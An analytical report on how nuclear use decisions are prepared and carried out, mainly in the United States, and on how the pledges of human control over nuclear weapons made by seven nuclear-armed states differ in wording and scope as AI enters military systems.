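# What pledges of human control over nuclear weapons cover and leave uncovered

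## How a decision to use nuclear weapons is prepared, made and carried out

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Since 2022 five of them have promised, in differing words, that humans will keep control over the use of these weapons as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through their armed forces. France, the UK and the US made the promise together in a paper for a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The presidents of China and the US made another when they met in November 2024. Pakistan endorsed a third text that year at an international summit on military AI. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) reported for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear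 Nexus*, that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position by October 2025.

All of these promises are political statements, not treaties, and the governments have not agreed on what the key terms mean or specified which actions must be left to humans. What a promise covers therefore depends on the steps that lead to nuclear use and on what people and machines do at each step. The United States has published more about its own process than any other state.

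### The system behind the decision

Specialists call the whole system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes it as the people, equipment and systems that let the president, in any circumstances, make informed nuclear decisions that can be carried out. Some estimates put the American system at about 250 separate parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). They include satellites, radars, aircraft and radio links, and are spread across the military services. The system has to meet two requirements that are in tension: a presidential order must always get through, and a weapon must never go off without one.

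Five official functions of NC3 appear in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*:

- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces.
- Planning: writing and revising the plans for using nuclear weapons.
- Decision-making: the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving them.
- Force direction: carrying out decisions to execute, terminate or disable, and preventing unauthorized use.
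- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

Other official lists divide the work differently. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, listed receiving presidential orders as a separate function (Hersman, Brewer and Claeys, *NC3*, 2020).

Dividing the process more finely, into seven stages, makes it easier to see who does what. Situation monitoring includes early warning and attack assessment, and planning includes option generation. Decision-making includes conference and advice, followed by authorization. Force direction includes execution and termination. Force management is continuous, so it has no stage of its own.

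Real events would not follow the seven in order. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, describes the president and advisers going back and forth between working out what is happening and working out what to do about it. It disputes the usual picture of a fast, one-way process from warning to launch, and treats an order to strike as one possible outcome, with no presumption in its favour. The political scientist Peter Feaver separates cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. The decision has to be made within minutes only in the first kind of case, when missiles are already on the way.

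### From the first warning to the president's order

Early warning begins with American satellites, which use infrared sensors to detect the heat of large rocket engines and send the data to ground stations for processing. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* describes how the data then go to three places at once: the joint US–Canadian air defence command (NORAD) in Colorado, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Later in the flight, ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom can track the missiles and estimate where they will land. The satellites and radars detect missiles automatically, and duty crews read the resulting reports.

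Attack assessment is the judgement of whether a warning is real and what it means. The Department of Defense divides it into four steps. First, sensors watch and report (surveillance). Staff and computers then combine those reports with intelligence (correlation). Next, crews check whether the warning is valid, using automated displays and voice calls to the sensor sites (warning). Finally, a commander evaluates how likely it is that an attack is under way (assessment). For North America that commander is the head of NORAD, whose personal judgement of the data is part of the official result. Analysts also weigh the state of the world, because the same signal means something different during a war than in a quiet week. The process compares data from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar.

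Most options are prepared long before a crisis. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, turn it into more detailed instructions, and military planners select targets and match weapons to them. Lawyers review the plans along the way. For each pairing of weapon and target, the planners calculate a damage expectancy, DE = PA × PD, where PA is the probability that the weapon arrives and PD the probability that it does the intended damage once it arrives. PA = WSR × PLS × PTP, where WSR is the reliability of the weapon system, PLS its chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch, and PTP its chance of penetrating defences. With invented values of 0.9 for WSR, 0.9 for PLS, 1 for PTP and 0.8 for PD, the damage expectancy is about 0.65. In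 a crisis, the briefers tell the president how likely an option is to achieve its aims, presumably based on figures of this kind.

The finished options are in the "Black Book", which a military aide carries near the president at all times. Jimmy Carter complained that the original was too dense to use in a hurry, and planners cut it down to a short list that a former aide compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". If nothing on the list fits, STRATCOM can write a new option, which it calls adaptive planning. Planners can prepare a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but a new plan for hundreds of weapons would take longer than a crisis allows, partly because lawyers and several staffs must still review it.

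When a warning comes in, officers well below the president confer by secure link, adding more senior people as the evidence gets stronger. On many of these calls, the officers find that the warning was a false alarm and never involve the White House. In a sudden large attack, the head of STRATCOM or the officer in charge at the Pentagon command center would bring the president in at once. When the president wants to discuss strike options, the call becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference". STRATCOM's commander would likely brief the president, and others would give their views if asked.

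It is uncertain how much advice a president would get. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that during exercises and real missile alerts, word often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes, he wrote, none of them took part, which left the president alone with the head of STRATCOM. The president would probably receive information by voice or video. Chambers and colleagues thought this was poor support for such a decision and reported that the Air Force was leading work on a better decision-support tool.

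Under the doctrine of sole authority, only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. The National Security Council adopted the principle in 1948, and the Pentagon restated it in 2024. The secretary of defense does not confirm the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Sole authority also covers first use, when no attack is on its way.

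To order the use of nuclear weapons, the president only has to choose an option and read out a code from a card, called the "biscuit", which proves his or her identity to the command center. The military holds the separate codes that unlock the weapons.

### From the order to the weapons

Execution begins when the Pentagon command center turns the president's choice into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text of about 150 characters. The message contains the number of the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the authentication codes with a sealed card from their own safe. If they match, the crews can assume that the president gave the order, but Blair notes that the command centers hold all the codes in the message.

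Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles. When both officers in a crew turn their keys, the crew casts one vote to launch. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if all six officers in the other three crews refused. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain. If the underground launch centers are out of action, a crew aboard an E-6B command aircraft can launch the land-based missiles.

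The last stage is termination. The Department of Defense lists the authorized termination of nuclear operations, alongside their authorized start, as one of the purposes of NC3. Yet no one can recall or disarm a ballistic missile in flight. Blair judged that if senior commanders tried to countermand an order that had already gone out to the crews, their message would almost certainly arrive too late to stop the launch. Bombers need about eight hours to get near their targets, and a crew can turn back until it releases its weapons. In practice, termination mostly means holding back weapons that have not yet been launched and ending the exchange.

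### Launch under attack

The version of this chain that leaves the least time is called launch under attack, which means firing US land-based missiles after an enemy has launched but before its warheads explode. Many writers call this launch on warning. The Pentagon and the State Department prefer "under attack", arguing that several independent sensors would have established the attack. Su and colleagues find that label misleading because no warhead would have exploded yet.

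A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast about half that. The estimates for each stage look like this:

| Stage | Time available or needed when missiles are incoming |
|---|---|
| Early warning | Satellites detect the launch almost at once; radars can follow about 10 minutes after launch |
| Attack assessment | A first statement of confidence within minutes |
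| Option generation | Done beforehand; at most a small new option |
| Conference and advice | The briefing on options may shrink to 30 seconds |
| Authorization | Under 10 minutes by the most common estimate |
| Execution | About 1 minute to send the order; land-based missiles can leave 2 minutes after crews receive it, submarine missiles about 15 |
| Termination | None for a missile that has left |

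Most of these figures come from Knight-Boyle, and the 30-second briefing comes from Blair. They are outside estimates, and they differ most on how long the president has. The Congressional Research Service says less than 10 minutes, Blair six or less, and Lewis, an arms control scholar, two to three at best. These estimates don't cover quite the same thing, since the longest includes taking in the information and reviewing the options, while Lewis counts only the time left to weigh options and consider alternatives. A president who waits for radar confirmation has used 10 of the 30 minutes, and Blair estimates that sending the order and launching the land-based force takes up to five more. By this rough sum, at most 15 minutes remain for assessing, assembling, briefing and deciding, provided nothing goes wrong. An attack from a nearby submarine would remove even that time.

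The pressure to launch quickly comes from the vulnerability of land-based missiles, whose silo locations an enemy knows, and of the command system, which an attack could cripple. Missiles on submarines at sea can be launched later. Defenders of the policy point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that no rule obliges the president to fire on warning, and Chambers and colleagues thought that a massive launch of land-based missiles would be the logical response in very few circumstances. Critics reply that the president has little of this freedom in practice. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said that planners had built a system that pushed the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair said in 2018 that exercises still featured this pressure. In 2019, Chambers and colleagues described more conversational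 conference scripts and training that focused less on one huge surprise attack. The pressure may have eased somewhat, although missile flight times have not changed.

### How other states differ

According to experts cited by Su and colleagues, the process in every nuclear-armed state includes a positive decision to use the weapons, high-level deliberation, information from both people and computers, and operations planned in advance. The broad sequence in the American case therefore applies to the other states too, though the people involved and the speed vary considerably.

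In India, a political council chaired by the prime minister is the only body that can authorize use, and an executive council supplies information and advice. Pakistan has a National Command Authority, also under its prime minister, and a military body, the Strategic Plans Division, that manages nuclear matters. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Russia, like the United States, as linking a very large system to a single decision-maker.

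The time available for a decision depends as much on the distance between adversaries as on their institutions. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. The American president, by comparison, has a few minutes.

The term NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) has a narrower meaning in China than in the United States. Su and colleagues report that in China it refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command-and-control systems. The American term also includes sensors, command posts, procedures and people. If both governments promised human control over "NC3", the Chinese promise could therefore cover mainly software, while the American one covered the whole organization.

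### Older automation and newer AI

Computers have been part of this work almost from the start. In the late 1950s the American SAGE system, one of the first computer networks, connected air-defence centers with the interceptors and missiles they controlled. Mishra and Reiner write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. That is true only if "AI" includes quite simple programs, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of automation.

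In rule-based automation, engineers write the conditions themselves, such as sounding an alert if a heat source exceeds a certain brightness and moves along a certain path. An inspector can in principle trace any output back to a rule. A machine-learning system derives its criteria from training examples, and even its designers may be unable to explain a particular result. It also needs many examples, and there have been few nuclear crises to train on. Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on large amounts of text. They can summarize reports, answer questions or draft a list of options in fluent prose, so they can be used at stages where older software was of little use.

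Saltini and colleagues expect AI to enter first in warning and decision support, where software would merge data from many sensors, help to separate real threats from false ones and give commanders a single picture of events. They put "adaptive targeting", the continual updating and re-ranking of targets, second. They also see a role for AI in routing messages through damaged or contested networks. Of the seven stages in the chain, these uses cover early warning, attack assessment, option generation, the advice that reaches the president and the transmission of the order. They do not cover authorization, where STRATCOM's commander said in 2025 that human judgement would remain final, while also calling AI central to modernizing the system.

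There is less evidence that any of this is already in service. Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that integration of the newest AI has begun, and point to work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. But that work consists of research and of testing the models' capabilities and risks, not of running a warning center. Su and colleagues found that many nuclear-armed states had explored AI for early warning, but that nobody had yet directly tied it to the warning systems that China and India are building up.

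## The pledges compared word by word

By mid-2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had put a statement about human control of nuclear weapons into an official text. That was two more than in October 2025, when Su and colleagues listed Russia and India among the states without a clear position. North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, have no such text. Neither has an entry in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a collection of national statements that the American research group last reviewed in July 2026.

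The association finds a "broad but loose consensus" among the seven for keeping a human in the loop. The consensus is loose in its wording, since only the United States has used the phrase "in the loop" in a pledge of its own. The other governments promised control, involvement, judgement or responsibility, and applied these words variously to weapons, decisions or the actions that surround a decision. The pledges also appear in different kinds of text, including a defence ministry's strategy, a conference paper, a sentence about a meeting of two presidents, a clause in an American statute and a diplomat's speech.

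### Three wordings in five months

The UK Ministry of Defence made the first pledge in its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of June 2022. It undertook to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and encouraged other nuclear states to follow. The surrounding passage is about deterrence. The strategy warns that AI could encourage "machine-speed escalation", but also says that it might give leaders better information and so reduce the risk of miscalculation. The pledge does not exclude any use of AI from the nuclear forces. It allows for such uses with the word "regardless" and promises that political control will continue despite them.

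The strategy does not define "political control", but a later British document comes close. The UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), written for the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states that only the prime minister can authorize the use of British nuclear weapons and that this "ensures that political control is always maintained". On that reading, political control consists of the prime minister's exclusive power to authorize their use. That passage does not explain the AI strategy, however, so the strategy may use the term differently.

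The pledge still stands. In March 2026 a member of parliament asked what safeguards applied to AI in the submarine force, and the defence minister Luke Pollard repeated the 2022 sentence almost unchanged. *Nuclear Weapons* (Pollard, 2026) replaces "any use of AI" with "any potential application of artificial intelligence" but does not change the promise.

The second wording, the control-and-involvement wording, comes from *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), which France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted jointly to the NPT review conference that opened in New York on 1 August 2022. The three governments said they would maintain "human control and involvement". They applied this to "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", meaning decisions "concerning nuclear weapons employment". This wording has spread more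 widely than any other.

The three governments opened the pledge with "Consistent with long-standing policy", presenting it as a description of existing practice and not as a new restraint. It is the seventh of nine points in a list of measures that they suggested the conference "could endorse". The conference ended without consensus and endorsed none of them. The sixth point also uses the word "control", but it is about custody and safety. It describes the three governments keeping their weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorized detonations, whereas the seventh is about who takes part in a decision and in carrying it out.

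The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, published in October 2022, contains a third wording of the pledge. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. The promise covers "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", specifically decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. The phrase "all actions critical to informing and executing" also appears in the joint paper, but the review changed the words around it. It replaced human control and involvement with a human in the loop, the unnamed sovereign with the president, and the general phrase about employment with two specific acts, starting and stopping.

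### From the political declaration to the statute

For a few months in 2023, the control-and-involvement wording seemed as if it might become a standard for many states. That February, the United States proposed a non-binding political declaration on military AI that other governments could join, with a nuclear clause based on the joint paper. The November 2023 version omitted the clause. Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told the United Nations that many states had welcomed the clause, but that her government had removed it so that it would not be a "stumbling block" for other potential endorsers.

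Lawfare's analysis *Too Much Too Soon*, published soon afterwards, describes the lost clause as a call for a human in the loop. The commitment Jenkins quoted does not contain that phrase. Commentators often treat the two wordings as the same promise, and the American government has used both, sometimes within weeks of each other. Earlier that November, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, had restated the human-in-the-loop wording from the Nuclear Posture Review.

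The clause reappeared in 2024 in the *Blueprint for Action*, the outcome document of the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in South Korea. The blueprint leaves the wording on human control and involvement unchanged but replaces the three governments' "we will maintain" with "especially crucial to maintain". This turns a promise about the signatories' own conduct into a judgement about what matters, which a state without nuclear weapons could share. According to the Arms Control Association, four nuclear-armed states endorsed the blueprint: the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan.

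China accepted a much shorter sentence, which uses the decision wording. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made this statement before and that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step.

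The American aim had been wider a year earlier. Press reports before the two presidents' meeting in November 2023 described an attempt to agree on keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which includes most of the chain from sensors to launch crews, but the meeting produced no such agreement. The 2024 sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It records what the two leaders affirmed and does not commit either government to any particular action. In 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* found it unclear whether the two had taken any steps in line with it.

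Five weeks after Lima the US Congress wrote its own version into law. Section 1638(b) of the defence authorization act for 2025, which the U.S. Code prints as a note on nuclear employment strategy, declares it American policy that AI efforts "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". "Safeguards" usually means international inspections of civilian nuclear material. Here it can only mean the protections around the weapons. Congress then listed three ways in which AI might do the damage:

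- through "the functionality of weapons systems";
- through "the validation of communications from command authorities";
- through the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear employment.

The Arms Control Association quotes only the last of these three items, with an ellipsis, so it reads like a separate rule that people must carry out the president's orders. In the full text, it falls under a general concern for safeguards. The grammar is awkward because it treats the principle as a way for AI to undermine something else, rather than as something AI might undermine, but the intention is clear enough. Section 1638 is the only one of these texts that is a statute, but the clause states a policy. It contains no prohibition, penalty or definition of a positive human action.

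### China, India, Pakistan and Russia in their own words

China returned to the subject a year after Lima, in a white paper on arms control dated 27 November 2025. The Chinese government wrote that it is essential for humans to bear "the ultimate responsibility" and keep control of "all relevant weapons systems", so as "to prevent unauthorized actions". The Arms Control Association counts this as a pledge about nuclear weapons. The sentence does not contain the word "nuclear", and it does not appear in the white paper's section on nuclear policy, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) reprints. Whether the pledge covers nuclear weapons depends on which systems count as "relevant". The wording leaves this unclear, though it would be odd if China meant to exclude its most dangerous weapons.

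The nuclear section describes control without mentioning AI or distinguishing humans from machines. In it, China says that strict laws and "reliable technical means" prevent unauthorized or accidental launches. It also says that command is highly centralized and that units act "in the strictest and most accurate compliance with the orders" of the Central Military Commission, the body chaired by Xi that directs the armed forces. Both passages reflect a fear that someone or something might act without orders. The Western texts of 2022 start instead from a concern about how leaders reach a decision and how others carry it out.

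India's pledge is the shortest. Vikram Misri, the foreign secretary and most senior official in the foreign ministry, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Before that, Su and colleagues had found little about AI and nuclear weapons in official Indian documents, with the discussion left to retired officers. Misri's phrase is wider than the decision wording in one respect, because decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons could include moving them, raising their alert level or choosing their targets, as well as using them. "Will remain" also implies that such decisions are already under human control.

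Pakistan has supported a principle that it attributes to other states. Besides endorsing the REAIM blueprint, it sent the United Nations a statement on military AI in response to General Assembly resolution 79/239. In it, Pakistan noted that some states have committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", and called this "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". None of the pledges by the other six contains the word "meaningful", which comes from the long debate over autonomous conventional weapons. By "nuclear-weapon states", Pakistan may have meant every state with nuclear weapons, but in the NPT the term covers only the five recognized powers, and Pakistan is not one of them. If it used the term in the NPT sense, it was urging the five to accept a principle without formally applying it to itself.

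Until recently, Russia had spoken only about military AI in general. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint but objected to several undefined terms, including "meaningful human control". Its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference applied the idea of human control to nuclear weapons. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), from the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, found no earlier official Russian text that did so.

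The report is available in two slightly different English versions. Strategic Simplicity quotes Russia as ensuring "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including "strict control" by the country's top military and political leaders. In the machine translation that the Arms Control Association uses, human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role", and the leaders exercise "strict oversight". The difference between "control" and "oversight" probably comes from the Russian word *kontrol*, which can mean checking and supervision as well as command. A leader who oversees a system may do much less than one who controls it, so a comparison with the English-language pledges should not rely heavily on either translation. Both versions use "involvement", "judgment" and "decisive". The sentence before this passage names the president as the person who decides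 on nuclear use, and the sentence after it calls the approach an "absolute constant" amid technological progress.

### The American and French reports to the 2026 conference

In its national report to the same conference, which the Arms Control Association dates to May 2026, the Trump administration kept most of the previous administration's loop wording, in a shorter form. It pledged that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases "for informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use.

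France's 2025 report, submitted a year ahead of the conference, refers back to the joint commitment of 2022 and adds no wording of its own. The reference appears under a heading about control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. French doctrine is more specific than the joint wording. In the National Strategic Review of July 2025, excerpted in the NPT Briefing Book, the French government describes the use of nuclear weapons as the sole responsibility of the president of the Republic, who also judges alone which interests are vital enough to defend in this way. It adds that France will not share the decision with its European partners. Of the three states that made the joint commitment, only France has since relied on its wording, while the American report and the British minister returned to national formulas in 2026.

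### The wordings side by side

The table gives the operative words of each text. "Stages named" lists only the stages a text mentions explicitly, so a broad phrase may cover more stages than are listed.

| Text | What the human must do | What is controlled | Stages named | Whose decision | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI strategy, June 2022 | Keep "political control" | "Our nuclear weapons" | None | Not named; "political" suggests elected leaders | "At all times"; "regardless of any use of AI" |
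| US–UK–French paper, August 2022 conference | Have "control and involvement" | Actions around the decision | Informing, executing | The state's | "All", "critical", "sovereign" |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Be "in the loop" | Actions around the decision | Informing, executing, initiating, terminating | The president's | "In all cases"; "all", "critical" |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Have "control and involvement" | Actions around the decision | Informing, executing | The state's | "Especially crucial"; "all", "critical", "sovereign" |
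| Biden–Xi sentence, November 2024 | Have "control" | The decision to use | The decision | Not named | None |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Take "positive human actions" | Carrying out the decision; also weapon functions and the checking of messages | Execution | The president's | "Should not compromise" |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | Take "ultimate responsibility"; have "control" | "Weapons systems" | None | Not named | "Relevant"; "to prevent unauthorized actions" |
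| India, February 2026 | Have "control" | Decisions "regarding nuclear weapons" | Decisions | Not named | None |
| Pakistan's UN statement | Have "control" | Employment decisions | Decisions | Not named | "Meaningful" |
| Russia's NPT report, 2026 | Have "involvement and judgment" | "The field of nuclear weapons" | None | The president's, named in the preceding sentence | "Decisive", "strict" |
| US NPT report, May 2026 | Be "in the loop" | Informing and executing the decision | Informing, executing, initiating, terminating | The president's | "In all cases" |

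France's report has no row of its own because it adds nothing to the joint paper.

### Differences that are easy to miss

No pledge contains the words "warning", "assessment" or "options". The closest term for the early part of the chain is "informing", which appears only in the joint paper, the REAIM blueprint and the two American executive texts. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and, through the blueprint, Pakistan have therefore accepted in writing that human control should extend to what informs the decision. China, India and Russia have not. Russia's phrase "field of nuclear weapons" may well be broad enough to cover what informs the decision, but it is too general to single out any stage.

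Congress left out "informing" too. Section 1638 requires human action in executing the president's decisions but doesn't address how the president makes them. The only pledge in statute therefore covers the last steps of the process, while researchers expect the newest AI to enter first at the early steps, in warning and decision support. But only Congress names the validation of messages, which launch crews perform when they compare codes before turning their keys. The statute and the executive branch's promise both cover execution, and each also covers something the other omits.

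Only American texts mention ending nuclear use, though section 1638 does not. The Nuclear Posture Review and the 2026 report both extend the human role to presidential decisions to "terminate" employment. The joint paper, which the British and French governments signed two months before the review appeared, refers only to "employment". One could argue that its wording covers a decision to stop, since that is also a decision "concerning" employment. That argument is harder to make for wording that refers to a decision to use nuclear weapons, which does not naturally include a decision to stop.

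In the joint paper, the word "sovereign" assigns the decision to the state without specifying which person must make it. Two of the three states that wrote the paper give a president the power to order nuclear use, and the third gives it to a prime minister, so a phrase naming one office would not have fitted them all. The loop wording and the Russian report do specify the person. The sentence from Lima does not, so any human in either country who controlled the decision would satisfy it as written, although Biden and Xi presumably did not have a junior officer in mind.

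In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, had recommended that states affirm a plainer rule, that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". None of the pledges uses the verb "authorize". The governments instead said that humans would control decisions, or would be involved in informing and executing them. In most of the texts, the act of giving the order is only implied.

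Several pledges about AI do not mention it. The three-page joint paper of 2022 never refers to AI, nor do the operative sentences of the loop wording, the decision wording and India's statement. Russia refers to "technological progress". Only the British strategy and section 1638 name AI in the pledge itself. Nuclear operations also rely on older, rule-based automation, and a promise of human control that does not mention AI applies, on its face, to that automation as much as to a machine-learning system. Section 1638 applies only where "artificial intelligence efforts" are at work, while the British pledge applies "regardless" of whether AI is used.

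The strength of the commitments also varies. The three governments of the joint paper, the British ministry and the Indian foreign secretary all used "will", while Congress used "should". China called human responsibility "essential", Biden and Xi affirmed a "need", Pakistan "supports" a principle, and Russia described in the present tense what it already ensures. The wording affects what a critic could accuse a government of breaking, though it does not make one text binding and another not. A government that writes "we will maintain" describes its own future conduct, which affirming a need does not quite do.

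The most important change is in the American pledge. The 2022 version placed a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, and the 2026 version places one "for" informing and executing them. Dropping "critical" seems to broaden the pledge, because the 2022 wording let officials automate any action they judged not to be critical. But dropping "all actions" seems to narrow it, because the 2022 wording applied to each critical action separately, while the new wording might be satisfied by one person somewhere in the flow of information to the president.

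The words "in all cases" do not make up for the lost reference to critical actions. The 2022 pledge had them too, as Hicks's restatement of November 2023 shows, and they refer to occasions rather than steps. The Arms Control Association treats the 2026 sentence as a reaffirmation of existing policy, and that may be all the administration intended. Someone shortening a long sentence could easily have produced the same result. Read literally, though, the 2026 sentence calls for a person in every case but no longer at each critical action.

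## What "in the loop", "control" and "involvement" require of a human

The three most common terms in the pledges, a human "in the loop", "control" and "involvement", require different things of the person.

A person is "in the loop" if a process stops at some point and cannot continue without their input. A person "on the loop" watches a process that runs by itself and will finish unless they step in to stop it. Both terms describe the person's position in the process, but not what the person knows, how much time they have, or whether they can realistically refuse.

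"Control" means power over the outcome. Someone who controls a process understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, can change the outcome, and has time to do so. Control comes in degrees and does not require a fixed position in the process. A leader who approves a rule has some control over everything that later follows from it, even when absent.

"Involvement" is the weakest of the three terms. It means taking part, which a person can do while contributing almost nothing. An officer who listens to a nuclear conference call and logs the time of each statement is involved in it. Control would normally seem to include involvement, yet the joint paper uses both words and does not explain why. One sensible reading is that "control" alone might permit a fully automatic step whose rules a human had approved in advance, whereas "involvement" would require somebody to take part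 when the step happens. The word may also have been added simply for emphasis. Either way, the governments joined the two with "and", so involvement cannot substitute for control.

China's white paper adds the notion of "ultimate responsibility". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) uses a similar phrase for a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual US defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. Responsibility determines who answers for the result. A commander can be responsible for a system that nobody could have stopped, so a promise of responsibility is not by itself a promise of control.

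### The loop in Pentagon weapons policy

The loop vocabulary comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Under the usual definition, which the Arms Control Association traces to the Pentagon in 2012, a human is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select specific targets and authorize attacks on them. That November the Pentagon issued its first directive on the subject, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Its policy section sorts weapons by who selects and engages the target ("engage" is the military term for attack) and does not contain the word "loop".

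A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop (2023) gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target without further guidance from the person who launched them. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone activates it. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can override. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats the popular terms "in the loop" as roughly semi-autonomous and "on the loop" as closest to operator-supervised.

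The directive required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators had to be able to understand the interface readily, receive traceable feedback on the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive barred uncrewed semi-autonomous weapons from picking new targets after losing their link to the operator. The Department of Defense allowed supervised weapons to choose their own targets, other than people, when defending crewed bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks. Most other autonomous uses of lethal force needed approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

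The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the phrase about human judgement. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, noted in its annotated copy of the directive that changing the phrase would have been very significant, because it was central to the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revision for keeping the ambiguities of the 2012 version. Some of the ambiguity is deliberate. According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that it kept the standard flexible because the right level of judgement varies with the setting. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

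Su and colleagues report that defenders of the judgement standard consider "in the loop" misleading because it suggests that someone interacts with the weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is close to impossible in practice. The United States therefore avoids the phrase for conventional weapons, although it chose it for nuclear ones.

### What survives the move to nuclear decisions

Applied literally, the 2012 categories make a land-based nuclear missile a semi-autonomous weapon with humans in the loop, because planners select the target in advance, a crew fires the missile, and the missile cannot choose another target on the way. It would still be classified this way if software had detected the attack, judged it to be real, ranked the options and drafted the president's briefing, because the weapons definition depends only on who selected the target and who fired. The classification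 would change only if software picked the targets itself.

The 2022 "in the loop" wording goes further by also covering actions that inform the president, though its meaning there is less clear. If the phrase means that a weapon must not be fired without a human, the equivalent rule for information might be that no warning reaches the president until a person has approved it. American duty crews already read the reports that satellites and radars generate, so such a person exists today, and would still exist if machine-learning software took over most of the analysis and decided which signals to put on the screen.

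The engineering conditions did not carry over. The 2023 directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", according to the list of exclusions reproduced by CNAS. A program that merges radar data or ranks strike options is not a weapon, so the directive's rules on understandable interfaces and traceable feedback do not apply to it, though other Pentagon rules on AI may.

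The nuclear pledge makes less allowance for time pressure than the Pentagon does in conventional defence. There, the Pentagon relaxed the human role for the attacks that leave the least time to react. A nuclear warning also leaves very little time, but the "in the loop" wording makes no exception for it.

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) takes a human in the loop to mean that people take an active part in a nuclear decision and must start any action. On that definition, a machine may not launch on its own judgement if the president is unpersuaded or cannot be reached. This default against launching is a real restriction, and the main one that the phrase secures.

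Human approval need not be built into the machine, however. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can find and attack targets by themselves. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. That approval step depends on design choices and operating procedure, and a military might be able to drop it without a new drone. A government could likewise order that a human be kept in the loop of a system that is technically able to operate without one.

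### Three people in the chain

The differences between the notions show up most clearly when a person is present but badly placed.

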